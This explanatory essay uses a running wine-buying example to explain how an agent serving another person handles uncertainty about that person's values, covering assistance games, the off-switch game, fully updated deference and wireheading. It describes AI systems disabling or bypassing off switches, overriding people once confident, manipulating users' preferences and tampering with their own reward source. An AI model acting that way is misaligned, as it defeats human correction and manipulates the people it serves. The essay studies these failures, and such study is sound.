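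Acting on a fixed estimate also spares Ann from calling Ben or wondering whether she should. If a call lowers her utility by 1 and her estimates are never off by more than 0.5, the 2e limit means no answer could improve her choice by more than 1, so Ben loses little when she doesn't call. An agent with a pointer can work this out too and won't call either, so fixing the estimate saves only the effort of working it out. That saving matters less when Ann makes the same choice repeatedly, since a single call could prevent a loss of 4 every month.

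Finally, once an estimate is fixed, nobody has a reason to manipulate its source. If Ann had a pointer, a merchant with too much Sauvignon could profit by convincing her that Ben has come to love it. With a fixed estimate, she buys the rosé whatever he says about Ben's tastes. He would have to deceive her before she fixed the estimate, when a successful lie would profit him for years, or deceive her about something else, such as what is in the bottles.

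Ann could get much of the predictability and most of the savings by keeping the pointer as her goal and adopting a rule of buying rosé, to be reviewed once a year or when something goes badly wrong. Strong enough evidence would still override the rule, so the merchant would still have a reason to fake some. Only a truly fixed estimate removes that reason, but it also stops Ann from responding to what Ben tells her. Fixing the estimate could be worth it if lies are common, the options are few and familiar, and Ben's tastes are stable. It would be a poor choice for a surrogate whose patient has a 30% chance of changing her mind, as long as the patient can still speak.

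## Treating the other's values as an unknown

An agent with a pointer to another person's utility function can treat that function much as she treats tomorrow's weather, as a fact she is unsure of and may learn more about. For example, a surrogate whose patient can still speak doesn't need to settle on a final estimate of the patient's values, because she can ask.

### The calculation

Ann lists the utility functions Ben might have and gives each a probability. She scores every bottle by averaging over the list, weighted by probability, and buys the one with the highest score. When she hears something new about Ben, she revises the probabilities and averages again.

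With a dead phone and probabilities of 45% and 55%, this led her to the rosé. Now suppose the shop assistant remembers that Ben's last purchase was a red. Ann thinks a Zinfandel drinker's last purchase would be red 80% of the time, and a Sauvignon drinker's 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ben is a Zinfandel drinker rises from 45% to

(0.45 × 0.8) / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.47 ≈ 77%.

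The bottles now score 7.7 for the Zinfandel, 2.3 for the Sauvignon and 6 for the rosé, so she buys the Zinfandel.

### When a pointer and an average function lead to the same choice

Let t stand for the kind of drinker Ben is, V_t for the function that goes with it, and x for the outcome of an act A. An agent with a pointer gives the act a score of

EU(A) = Σ_x P(x | A) · Σ_t P(t | x, A) · V_t(x).

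The inner sum averages the candidate functions, weighting each by P(t | x, A), the probability of kind t given that Ann does A and x comes about.

Suppose that nothing Ann does can change Ben's tastes, and that nothing in the outcome carries any news about them. Then P(t | x, A) is the same for every act and outcome, namely today's probability P(t). The inner sum becomes Σ_t P(t) · V_t(x), which is the average function, V̄(x), and the score becomes

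EU(A) = Σ_x P(x | A) · V̄(x).

This is what Ann would maximise if she had adopted the average function as her goal. Every act gets the same score either way, so she makes the same choice. Her own function U doesn't depend on Ben's kind, so adding it to both scores keeps them equal. The proof also covers long plans, if A stands for the whole plan and x for everything that follows from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as well known in AI research. An artificial agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves as it would if someone replaced its uncertainty with the average.

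News can matter even if it never reaches Ann. Suppose the shop also sells a voucher for one bottle, which Ben would exchange for his favourite. With a pointer, Ann scores the voucher at 10, since he gets the right wine whichever kind he is. With the average function as her goal, she expects him to come home with a Zinfandel, which she scores at 4.5, or a Sauvignon, which she scores at 5.5. The voucher is then worth 0.45 × 4.5 + 0.55 × 5.5 ≈ 5.1 to her, and she buys the rosé. So the two goals part when the outcome can depend on Ben's tastes, whether through what Ann hears or through what Ben does. (They can also part when Ann is able to change his tastes, which raises problems of its own.)

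### What a phone call is worth

Let p be Ann's probability that Ben is a Zinfandel drinker. If she calls, she will buy the right bottle and end up with 10 − 1 = 9. If she doesn't, she can expect the largest of 10p from the Zinfandel, 10(1 − p) from the Sauvignon and 6 from the rosé. The rosé is always worse than calling, so she calls when 10p and 10(1 − p) are both less than 9, which is when p is between 10% and 90%.

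| Probability that Ben is a Zinfandel drinker | Best expected utility without calling | Value of his answer | Does she call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6 (rosé) | 4 | Yes |
| 70% | 7 (Zinfandel) | 3 | Yes |
| 85% | 8.5 (Zinfandel) | 1.5 | Yes |
| 90% | 9 (Zinfandel) | 1 | Indifferent |
| 95% | 9.5 (Zinfandel) | 0.5 | No |

The value of information is the gain before she subtracts the cost of the call. Less reliable information is worth less. If Ann starts at 45% and asks the assistant about Ben's last purchase, she will buy the Zinfandel if it was red and the Sauvignon if it was white. She will be right 80% of the time, which gives her 8 on average, so the assistant's memory is worth 2.

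The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, states the theorem in a form that comes to

Σ_E P(E) · max_A EU(A | E) ≥ max_A EU(A),

where E runs over the possible answers. On the left, the agent picks the best act for each answer. On the right, she picks one act for all of them. She can always ignore the answer and do what she would have done anyway, so the left side can't be smaller.

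Good's theorem assumes that learning uses up nothing the agent values and doesn't change her options or utilities. It also assumes that she maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that an agent may refuse free information for fear that it will mislead her if she gives extra weight to bad outcomes or isn't sure that she will update correctly. If Ann knows that she tends to believe the last person she spoke to, she may have good reason to avoid the wine merchant. Neth thinks artificial agents would also doubt that they will update correctly, because exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general.

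### How large to make each candidate's numbers

In the wine shop, doubling all the Sauvignon drinker's numbers moved Ann from the rosé to the Sauvignon, although his preferences stayed the same. If she doubles the Zinfandel drinker's numbers instead, the averages at 45% and 55% become

- Zinfandel: 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 0 = 9
- Sauvignon: 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 10 = 5.5
- Rosé: 0.45 × 12 + 0.55 × 6 = 8.7

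and she buys the Zinfandel.

The doubling also changes when she calls. She still stops calling once she is 90% sure that Ben is a Zinfandel drinker, but she now needs to be 95% sure that he is a Sauvignon drinker, because wrongly guessing Sauvignon is twice as bad as before.

Ben can't settle the scale for Ann. He can say which wine he likes, but the scale depends on how much pleasing him would matter if he were a Zinfandel drinker, compared with how much it would matter if he were a Sauvignon drinker. He is only one of these, and his preferences don't determine the comparison. Ann needs a normalisation, and the obvious one, which the original table used, assigns 10 to each candidate's favourite bottle in the shop and 0 to his least favourite.

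That rule has an odd consequence. Suppose the shop adds a retsina. The Sauvignon drinker finds it exactly as bad as the Zinfandel. The Zinfandel drinker loathes it and would give it −10 on his old scale. Rescaling his numbers to run from 0 to 10 gives the following table.

| | Zinfandel | Sauvignon | Rosé | Retsina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Ben is a Zinfandel drinker | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| If Ben is a Sauvignon drinker | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
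| Average at 45% and 55% | 4.5 | 7.75 | 6.9 | 0 |

Ann now buys the Sauvignon instead of the rosé because of a bottle she would never have bought. She could avoid this by setting the range over every wine in France rather than the ones in the shop. The answer would then depend on how bad the worst wine in France is for each candidate. That seems no less arbitrary, though it would stay the same from one shop to the next.

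### Guarding against the worst case

Averaging is only one way to combine the candidates. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) designed artificial agents whose reward depends partly on how well others will do after the agent has finished. The agent has a list of functions, each with a probability, and a "caring coefficient", which serves as the weight a. The formula is the same whether the list represents several people or several guesses about one person. Since the guesses are part of the reward, an agent that averages them has a fixed estimate in the sense used here.

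Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider a worst-case rule, which scores an outcome by its lowest value under any candidate with a positive probability. A third rule, meant to prevent harm, averages over the candidates but gives no credit for improving on the starting point. Suppose Ben already has a bottle of rosé, which Ann can exchange, and she is 95% sure that he is a Zinfandel drinker.

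| Rule | Zinfandel | Sauvignon | Rosé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| No credit for improvement | 5.7 | 0.3 | 6 |

Only the averaging rule gives him the Zinfandel. The worst-case rule would leave him with the rosé even if Ann were 99.9% sure, because a candidate's probability doesn't matter under that rule unless it is zero. Under the worst-case rule she would also call to ask however sure she was, because a call guarantees her 9 whichever candidate is real.

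In this example, the worst-case rule gives the same answer after the doubling, since the rosé's lowest score is still 6. But unlike averaging, it can give a different answer when a constant is added to one drinker's numbers. If Ann adds 100 to all the Zinfandel drinker's numbers, which again leaves his preferences unchanged, the Sauvignon drinker's score is the lowest for every wine, so she buys the Sauvignon.

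Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recommend the worst-case rule for avoiding rare disasters. That makes sense if one of the candidate utility functions describes someone allergic to red wine. For everyday choices, though, the rule means that the strangest candidate determines the choice, and adding more candidates makes this problem worse.

### Dewey's value-learning agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that designers of AI should give an agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. According to the reference entry *Value learning*, he was looking for an alternative to agents that learn by maximising a reward signal, because what earns the reward can come apart from what people value. In the notation above, his agent chooses the act with the highest

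Σ_h P(h | A) · Σ_t P(t | h) · V_t(h),

where h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes.

The agent weighs the candidates by the probabilities it would have at the end of each history, which gives it a reason to learn. In one history, Ann calls Ben, hears "Zinfandel" and buys it. Under her current probabilities, the bottle scores 4.5, or 3.5 after subtracting 1 for the call, so calling looks like a mistake. Under the probabilities she would have after hearing Ben's answer, it scores 10, or 9 after subtracting 1 for the call.

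Once the designer has fixed the list of candidate utility functions and the rule for updating their probabilities, the inner sum depends only on the history, so it is itself a fixed utility function over histories. Dewey's agent can revise its view of what people want, but it has no reason to revise the rule that connects evidence with what they want, so it will follow that rule even if the designer got it wrong.

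### Assistance games

Dewey's formula treats the other person as a source of evidence. In an assistance game, that person is also a player. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game between a person and an assistant who share a reward function R. The function depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ and the assistant doesn't, although it starts with probabilities for the possible values. At each step k they take actions a_H and a_R in a situation s, and both try to maximise the expected value of

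Σ_k γ^(k−1) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Neither gains by deceiving the other. The person may have a reason to choose an action partly because it is informative, as Ben does if he leaves an empty Zinfandel bottle where Ann will see it.

Researchers introduced such games in 2014 and 2016, under other names, but for years they solved only tiny ones, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The person sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and each incorrect placement or removal loses 1.

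A standard trial-and-error learning method failed. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learnt to do almost nothing, and even the best adjusted version built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from planning. Their assistant predicts how likely each type of block is to belong at each position, and it uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. It built about 27% of the house, and the number of actions a simulated person needed fell from 200 to 158.

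Real people also tried the assistant and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert got 1.7, and the expert got 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the first assistant learnt from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the row.

To infer what people want from what they do, an assistant needs a fair idea of how they act. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated people for training an assistant. Those that simply maximised their points finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The best assistants came from simulations that combined imitation of recorded players with some planning. They propose training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions, so that the chatbot has a reason to ask what the user means.

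Two papers from July 2026 concern what an assistant can achieve in principle. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a game that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. In each round the person has a preference, which may be new, and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees how much reward they both received. The two players have to work out a code as they go, such as which hint means which wine. Even with ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies.

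Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning methods that run in a reasonable time and, over many rounds, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. The guarantee is for the worst case, so an assistant may do better in a particular game. It also assumes that the person's preferences don't respond to what the assistant does.

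The other July paper is relevant to what happens when an assistant is confident but wrong. It is easier to follow after a simpler game, in which the assistant can hand over the decision.

### Letting the other person decide

Suppose Ann is considering ordering a case of unusual wine for Ben's party. She thinks there is a 60% chance it would be worth 10 to him and a 40% chance it would be worth −10. If she orders it, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she drops the idea, it is 0. She can also propose it to Ben and do as he says. If he makes no mistakes, he accepts when it is worth 10 and declines when it is worth −10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

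This is the off-switch game, devised by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a person can turn a robot off. Turning the robot off corresponds to declining the proposal, and disabling the switch corresponds to ordering without asking. They proved that if the person always decides correctly, a robot that wants to maximise the person's utility never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. Its gain is the smaller of the expected benefit in the good cases, here 6, and the expected harm in the bad ones, here 4. So Ann gains 4 by asking, the difference between 6 and 2.

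If Ann had instead adopted the average function as her goal, she would score the case of wine at 2 whatever Ben said. Since he would accept it 60% of the time, asking would be worth only 1.2 to her, and she would order without asking.

People do make mistakes. Suppose Ben gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the wine would suit him. Asking is now worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

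which is more than 2 as long as e is below 40%. More generally, if Ann thinks the wine is good for Ben with a probability p of at least 50%, ordering is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. She should ask when e is less than 1 − p. In other words, with equal stakes on both sides, she should leave the decision to whichever of them is less likely to be wrong.

| Ann's confidence that the wine is good for Ben | Ordering | Asking, if he never errs | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
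|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The tolerance for error can be even smaller when the stakes are unequal. In Neth's example, an AI assistant can book a hotel for its user. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if she never makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking.

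This may seem to contradict Good's theorem, but leaving a decision to someone is different from learning what she thinks. An agent that defers has to act on the answer even if it thinks the answer is probably a mistake. Suppose Ann is 95% sure that Ben would like the wine and he errs 10% of the time. If he declines, the probability that he would like it falls to

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 68%,

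so she still expects ordering to be better for him than dropping the idea. Hearing his answer does no harm by her standard, but it also makes no difference, because she would order the wine either way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent shouldn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car should not give a toddler on board an off switch. They also studied people who err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the game to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the person send messages, which may be costly, and assume that her rationality is limited. They confirm that an AI system refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain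 about her utility.

Too much uncertainty can make the robot less useful. In a version where the robot has noisy information about the person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. An underconfident robot is easy to correct but achieves little, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

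So far, Ann's candidates have always included Ben's real utility function. Suppose instead that he has stopped drinking, and that Ann gave this a probability of zero. He calls and asks for no wine. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by how well it explains the call, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero. Ann will conclude that he is being polite, and will keep trying to work out which of two kinds of wine drinker he is.

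Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how much harm such a mistake can do. (Researchers introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name CIRL.) In the paper's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot counts the loss as a large gain and expects the risky action to yield 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. The faulty robot and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected utility. The other 95% of cases can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

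An off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, since the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and turn the robot off if it does something else. This arrangement is worth 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can find a way. Carey notes that the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is still correct but doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the robot's probabilities and reward function contain no such errors. He adds that a wrong set of initial probabilities would do the same damage as a wrong sign.

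A less dramatic error is to leave out something the person cares about. Milli and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot obeys a person less than it should if its model of their preferences lacks some relevant features, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant ones. Ann can make the same mistake by assuming that Ben cares only about the colour of a wine when he also cares about the producer. When he accepts one Zinfandel and refuses another, he will seem careless to her. She will raise her estimate of his error rate, and may then stop deferring to him about white wines as well.

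Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that designers include too many features rather than too few. The robot with extra features still did better for the person than one that followed every order. They also propose a test: the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model could have predicted the orders. Ann could do this too, and after a few puzzling refusals she might suspect her model instead of Ben.

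### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose Ben is about to cook his dinner, and Ann is a much better cook. She knows that he wants one of three dishes but not which one. She expects the dinner to be worth 4 to him if she takes over now and 7 if she leaves the cooking to him. So far, she has a reason to let him send her out of the kitchen.

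But she can also watch what he takes out of the fridge, work out which dish he wants, and then take over. She expects him to get 9 that way. Once she has learnt what she can, she no longer has a reason to leave the cooking to him. Because she can foresee this, she already has a reason not to let him send her out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the same gap in their model, where the robot learns only from the person's use of the switch. If it had other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide.

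If Ann's 9 is correct, and Ben doesn't mind being pushed aside, he gets a better dinner and has little to complain about. But she would reason the same way if the 9 were wrong. If what he wants isn't among her three dishes, or if she misreads what he takes from the fridge, he doesn't get the 9 she estimated. She treats his protests as one more piece of evidence, which she may have already allowed for.

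Making her permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem. If Ben's behaviour is informative about what he wants, she can learn from it and stop deferring. If it isn't, she has no reason to think he will do better than she would. Where no evidence could resolve her doubt, she averages the utility functions he might have and, by the equivalence result, acts as if that average were her own goal.

Defenders of the approach reply that such cases come from a bad list of candidates or a bad way of interpreting people, and have little to do with deference. If the truth is on the list and the agent interprets the evidence correctly, it refuses only when it should. Critics mostly accept this, but they doubt that anyone can write such a list, which is why they wanted an agent that steps aside. I think both sides are right. The objection gives no reason to prefer a fixed estimate, which has the same fault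 from the start, but it does show that uncertainty about someone's values is no substitute for a switch that works even when the agent is wrong about them.

### Confident and mistaken

An agent who is sure of the wrong answer will also act without asking, even if she hasn't finished learning. If Ann is 95% sure that Ben drinks Sauvignon, she buys it without calling him, just as she did when she was certain.

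Now suppose Ben calls Ann and asks for Zinfandel. She thinks that what he says on the phone is wrong 10% of the time, perhaps because the line is bad. The probability that he is a Zinfandel drinker rises from 5% to 32%, but the Sauvignon still scores highest, at 6.8 against 6 for the rosé and 3.2 for the Zinfandel. She buys the same bottle as an agent with a fixed estimate would. If he repeats the request in a second call, and the errors are independent, the probability rises to 81% and she buys the Zinfandel.

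| Ann's initial probability that Ben is a Zinfandel drinker | After one call | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32%, Sauvignon | 81%, Zinfandel | 97%, Zinfandel |
| 1% | 8%, Sauvignon | 45%, rosé | 88%, Zinfandel |
| 0% | 0%, Sauvignon | 0%, Sauvignon | 0%, Sauvignon |

So a pointer protects Ben only if he gets enough chances to correct her before she acts. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case in which there are none. A person and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. After two blocks, the person must put the next one at the side to build the shape she wants. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

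The robot interprets her move as if she were building alone. If she wanted the other shape, it reasons, she would have been equally likely to put her block at the side or on top. So when she puts it at the side, this is only twice as likely if she wants her shape as if she wants the other. If the robot gave her shape a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it

2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.3, that is about 46%, still less than half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she can't stop it from building that shape. This is true even if the robot takes her to be perfectly rational, so human error isn't the cause.

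Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should assume the person is trying to be understood. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made that obvious by putting her block on top. She didn't, so she probably wants the shape that begins at the side. They prove that, for a certain class of assistance games, a robot that reasons this way can identify the person's goal from a single move, whatever it believed beforehand. They also checked this in the block-building game.

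Earlier researchers worried that such a robot would make mistakes with people who aren't trying to send a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it is at least easier to steer than one that takes every move literally. That seems right for a person who can learn how the robot interprets her moves. But if someone puts a block at the side without thinking, the robot may well be too quick to revise its estimate of what they want.

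## What a pointer refers to, and how an agent can alter it

In the block-building game, the person wants one of two shapes and knows which, so the robot has a definite fact to find out. "Whatever Ben prefers" is vaguer, because Ben may say one thing, buy another and change his mind by next year. Ann therefore has to decide which facts about him would make her estimate correct.

### Five readings of "whatever Ben prefers"

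Ann is buying a bottle for Ben to open on his birthday next year, and she happens to know everything relevant about him.

| Ann aims at | What she knows | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| What he says | He asked for rosé, because he thought it would be cheap | Rosé |
| What he chooses | When he shops alone, he grabs the Merlot beside the till | Merlot |
| What he wants now | He likes Zinfandel best of all the wines he knows | Zinfandel |
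| What he would want if informed | Red wine gives him headaches, which he blames on his new glasses | Sauvignon |
| What he will want later | He is about to move to Jerez, where he will come to prefer sherry | Sherry |

More evidence wouldn't help her. Her pointer is incomplete, and each way of completing it leads to a different bottle.

Ann can easily find out what Ben says he wants, and taking his word for it respects his right to decide. But he may only be polite, and he might have answered a different question differently. His purchases are less likely to be a courtesy, because they cost him money, but they also reflect his habits and mistakes. If Ann corrects for the mistakes by asking what he would want if he knew more, she has to decide how much more. One sentence about headaches would make him prefer the Sauvignon, while a two-year course in winemaking might give him tastes that he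 would now find ridiculous. Ann could go by his present liking for Zinfandel without such speculation, but he won't open the bottle until next year, when he will want sherry.

For a birthday present, it seems best to combine two of these and aim at what Ben will want on the day, given the truth about his headaches. That would be wrong for other errands. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. She had asked it to refuse exactly this kind of request, but she is also an adult who has changed her mind.

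It can even be unclear whether someone has changed. If Ben asks for Zinfandel in May and Sauvignon in June, his taste may have changed, or he may have no firm preference and answer more or less at random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses this problem for AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements. The paper recommends giving different weights to a person's answers if the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise if the answers merely waver. The right choice depends on why the answers differ, which the answers alone may not show.

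Giving examples instead of a description doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski imagines an AI system that learns what "building a bridge" means from cases that people have labelled. A film of a bridge going up will satisfy the system if it judges by its camera, but not if it judges by its model of the physical world. Even then, the concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" always fits the examples at least as well as the intended one. More examples can't rule it out, because people would have to label those too.

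One commenter finds this frustrating, since a system with a good model of the world ought to understand "do things like that". The respondent shares the intuition but says that avoiding such failures seems to require changing how the system gets its feedback. Demski tentatively suggests asking people about hypothetical cases, including worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to explain its concepts in terms people understand, which is also a hard problem.

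### When there is no fact behind the estimate

All five readings assume that Ben has preferences of some kind for Ann to find. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) starts instead from a purely physical world, modeled as a cellular automaton, which is a set of cells that each have one of a few states and change by a fixed rule. Nothing in the model is labeled an agent. A structure is any pattern of states on a finite group of cells, and Oesterheld asks what, if anything, a given structure is trying to achieve.

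With a very odd organism, one might put it into different surroundings and see what it tends to increase. This isn't enough, because almost everything increases entropy, and nobody takes that to be what almost everything wants. Some goals are also too contrived to be plausible. Oesterheld captures both points with Bayes' rule:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s),

where s is a structure that exists at a certain time and u is a utility function over whole histories of the world. P(u) is higher for simpler functions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. It is low if the structure serves u badly, and also if a great many other structures would serve u just as well.

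Suppose a small machine fetches bottles of Zinfandel. Its goal might be "fetch a red", with a prior probability of 0.6 because it is simpler, or "fetch a Zinfandel", with 0.4. If four designs serve the first goal equally well and only two serve the second, the probability of choosing this design is 1/4 under the first goal and 1/2 under the second. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.15 and 0.20, so the machine's goal is "fetch a red" with a probability of 43% and "fetch a Zinfandel" with 57%.

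Oesterheld then defines how well a history h goes for the structure as

Σ_u P(u | s) · u(h).

This resembles Ann's average over the two kinds of wine drinker, but the probabilities mean something different. Ann's 45% reflected her ignorance of a fact about Ben. Oesterheld denies that there is an actual utility function for these probabilities to be about, because only the structure itself exists. Even if Ann knew the position of every atom in Ben, she would still have a distribution over utility functions, and her pointer would refer to that distribution.

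This gives "Ben's utility function" a meaning even if his choices don't fit any single function. But Oesterheld accepts that the prior probabilities are subjective, so two people with complete knowledge of Ben could still disagree about his goal. Oesterheld also leaves the problem of scale open. Time raises another difficulty, because each structure has its own distribution at each moment and the overall goal adds up the results for every structure that ever exists. An agent maximising this sum could satisfy the structures that would exist anyway, or create ones with goals that are easy to satisfy.

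### Making Ben easy to please

Ann can do the same to Ben. Suppose her pointer refers to whatever he prefers when he drinks the wine, and she will supply him with a bottle a week for ten weeks. He assigns a utility of 10 to Zinfandel and 2 to the red from the corner shop. Buying Zinfandel requires a drive that lowers Ann's own utility by 5 each time, while the corner shop is next door. She could also spend an evening persuading him to like the corner-shop red, using flattery about his palate and invented praise from critics. That would lower her own utility by 6, and afterwards he would assign the corner-shop red a utility of 10.

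As long as Ann couldn't change Ben's tastes, her acts could only help her learn more about which utility function was his. Now they can also change which function is his. Instead of finding a wine he likes, she can make him like a particular wine, if that is easier.

| Plan | By Ben's tastes when he drinks | By Ben's present tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch Zinfandel every week | 10 × (10 − 5) = 50 | 50 |
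| Buy the corner-shop red | 10 × 2 = 20 | 20 |
| Win him round, then buy the corner-shop red | 10 × 10 − 6 = 94 | 10 × 2 − 6 = 14 |

If Ann's pointer refers to Ben's later tastes, she gets him to like the wine. She already knows precisely what he likes today, so better information wouldn't stop her. Complaints from Ben wouldn't stop her either, because afterwards he enjoys the wine and thanks her for it. An agent that had fixed the correct estimate at the start would have no reason to change his tastes, so here the pointer creates a danger that a fixed estimate doesn't.

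In this example, normalisation caps Ben's scale at 10. Without that cap, Ann could do better still by making him care twice as much about the corner-shop red.

An agent can influence other referents too. A pointer to what Ben says is the easiest to abuse. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways in which an artificial agent that learns its values from people's answers could get the answers it wants. It could ask when they are tired, use leading questions or ambiguous words, pick the person most likely to agree, or offer a bribe. Ann might instead aim at what Ben would want if he were informed. If the order in which he hears the facts affects what he would want, the result may depend on what she imagines telling him first.

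Carroll and colleagues give a starker case. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He now rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so its total is positive from the third step on. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained on clicks optimize roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

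A system that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but short-term planning has its own dangers. Misleading headlines get clicks but later make users distrust the site, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for that loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### The function in the box and "the function in the box"

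Demski traces this kind of failure to a confusion of use and mention. "Ben is tall" uses Ben's name to talk about Ben, while "'Ben' has three letters" mentions the name. Suppose a program that orders wine keeps its utility function in a separate module, a box. If the program predicts the box's output and chooses whatever makes that number highest, it is maximising "the function in the box", whatever function is there. Its best plan would then be to replace that function with one that gives every bottle a million.

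Alternatively, the program could maximise the function that is in the box now, using it to score every plan, including the plan of replacing it. That function gives points for good wine and none for large numbers, so the program has no reason to tamper with it.

Researchers use the word "wireheading" for an agent's tampering with the source of its own reward. Demski calls the version with the box the easy problem of wireheading, because an agent can solve it by applying the utility function directly.

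The hard problem arises when the function isn't in a box. Ben's function is part of Ben, and Ann can't have him evaluate each of her plans before she chooses. If she writes down a copy of his function, she is back to a fixed estimate. Dewey's agent puts a rule for learning the function in the box, but the rule has to define how much the person likes a plan. Demski thinks an agent can usually manipulate whatever such a definition refers to.

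An agent may be able to influence what its pointer refers to even if the referent is hypothetical. Demski considers an agent whose goal is whatever an idealised society would settle on after long reflection. The agent can't lobby the society, which doesn't exist, but it may still influence the outcome if the society's reflections include predicting how an agent like it would behave, or consulting a copy of it. The agent's way of choosing then helps determine the goal the society settles on, and the agent may prefer a way of choosing that leads to a goal it can easily achieve. Ann would be in a similar position if she aimed at what Ben would want after talking it over with his best friend, and she was the best friend.

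### Judging by what Ben wants now

The right-hand column of the ten-week table suggests a simple remedy, which is for Ann to score every plan by Ben's present tastes. Persuading him to change them is then worth 14 and fetching the Zinfandel is worth 50, so she leaves his tastes alone.

The drawback is that she also ignores changes that he would welcome. If Ben comes to love Sauvignon on his own, she keeps fetching Zinfandel, much as an agent with a copied function would. She may even try to change him back. In the conspiracy example, if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system records his preferences and later loses interest, the system will try to convert him again, because it still judges by the recorded preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They note that recording his preferences again periodically might not help, since someone the system has kept interested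 in conspiracies may ask for more of the same. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient endorses while he is still attached to unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourages those habits.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to whole societies. If many people use assistants that keep their initial values, the assistants could anchor their users to those values and slow moral change in general.

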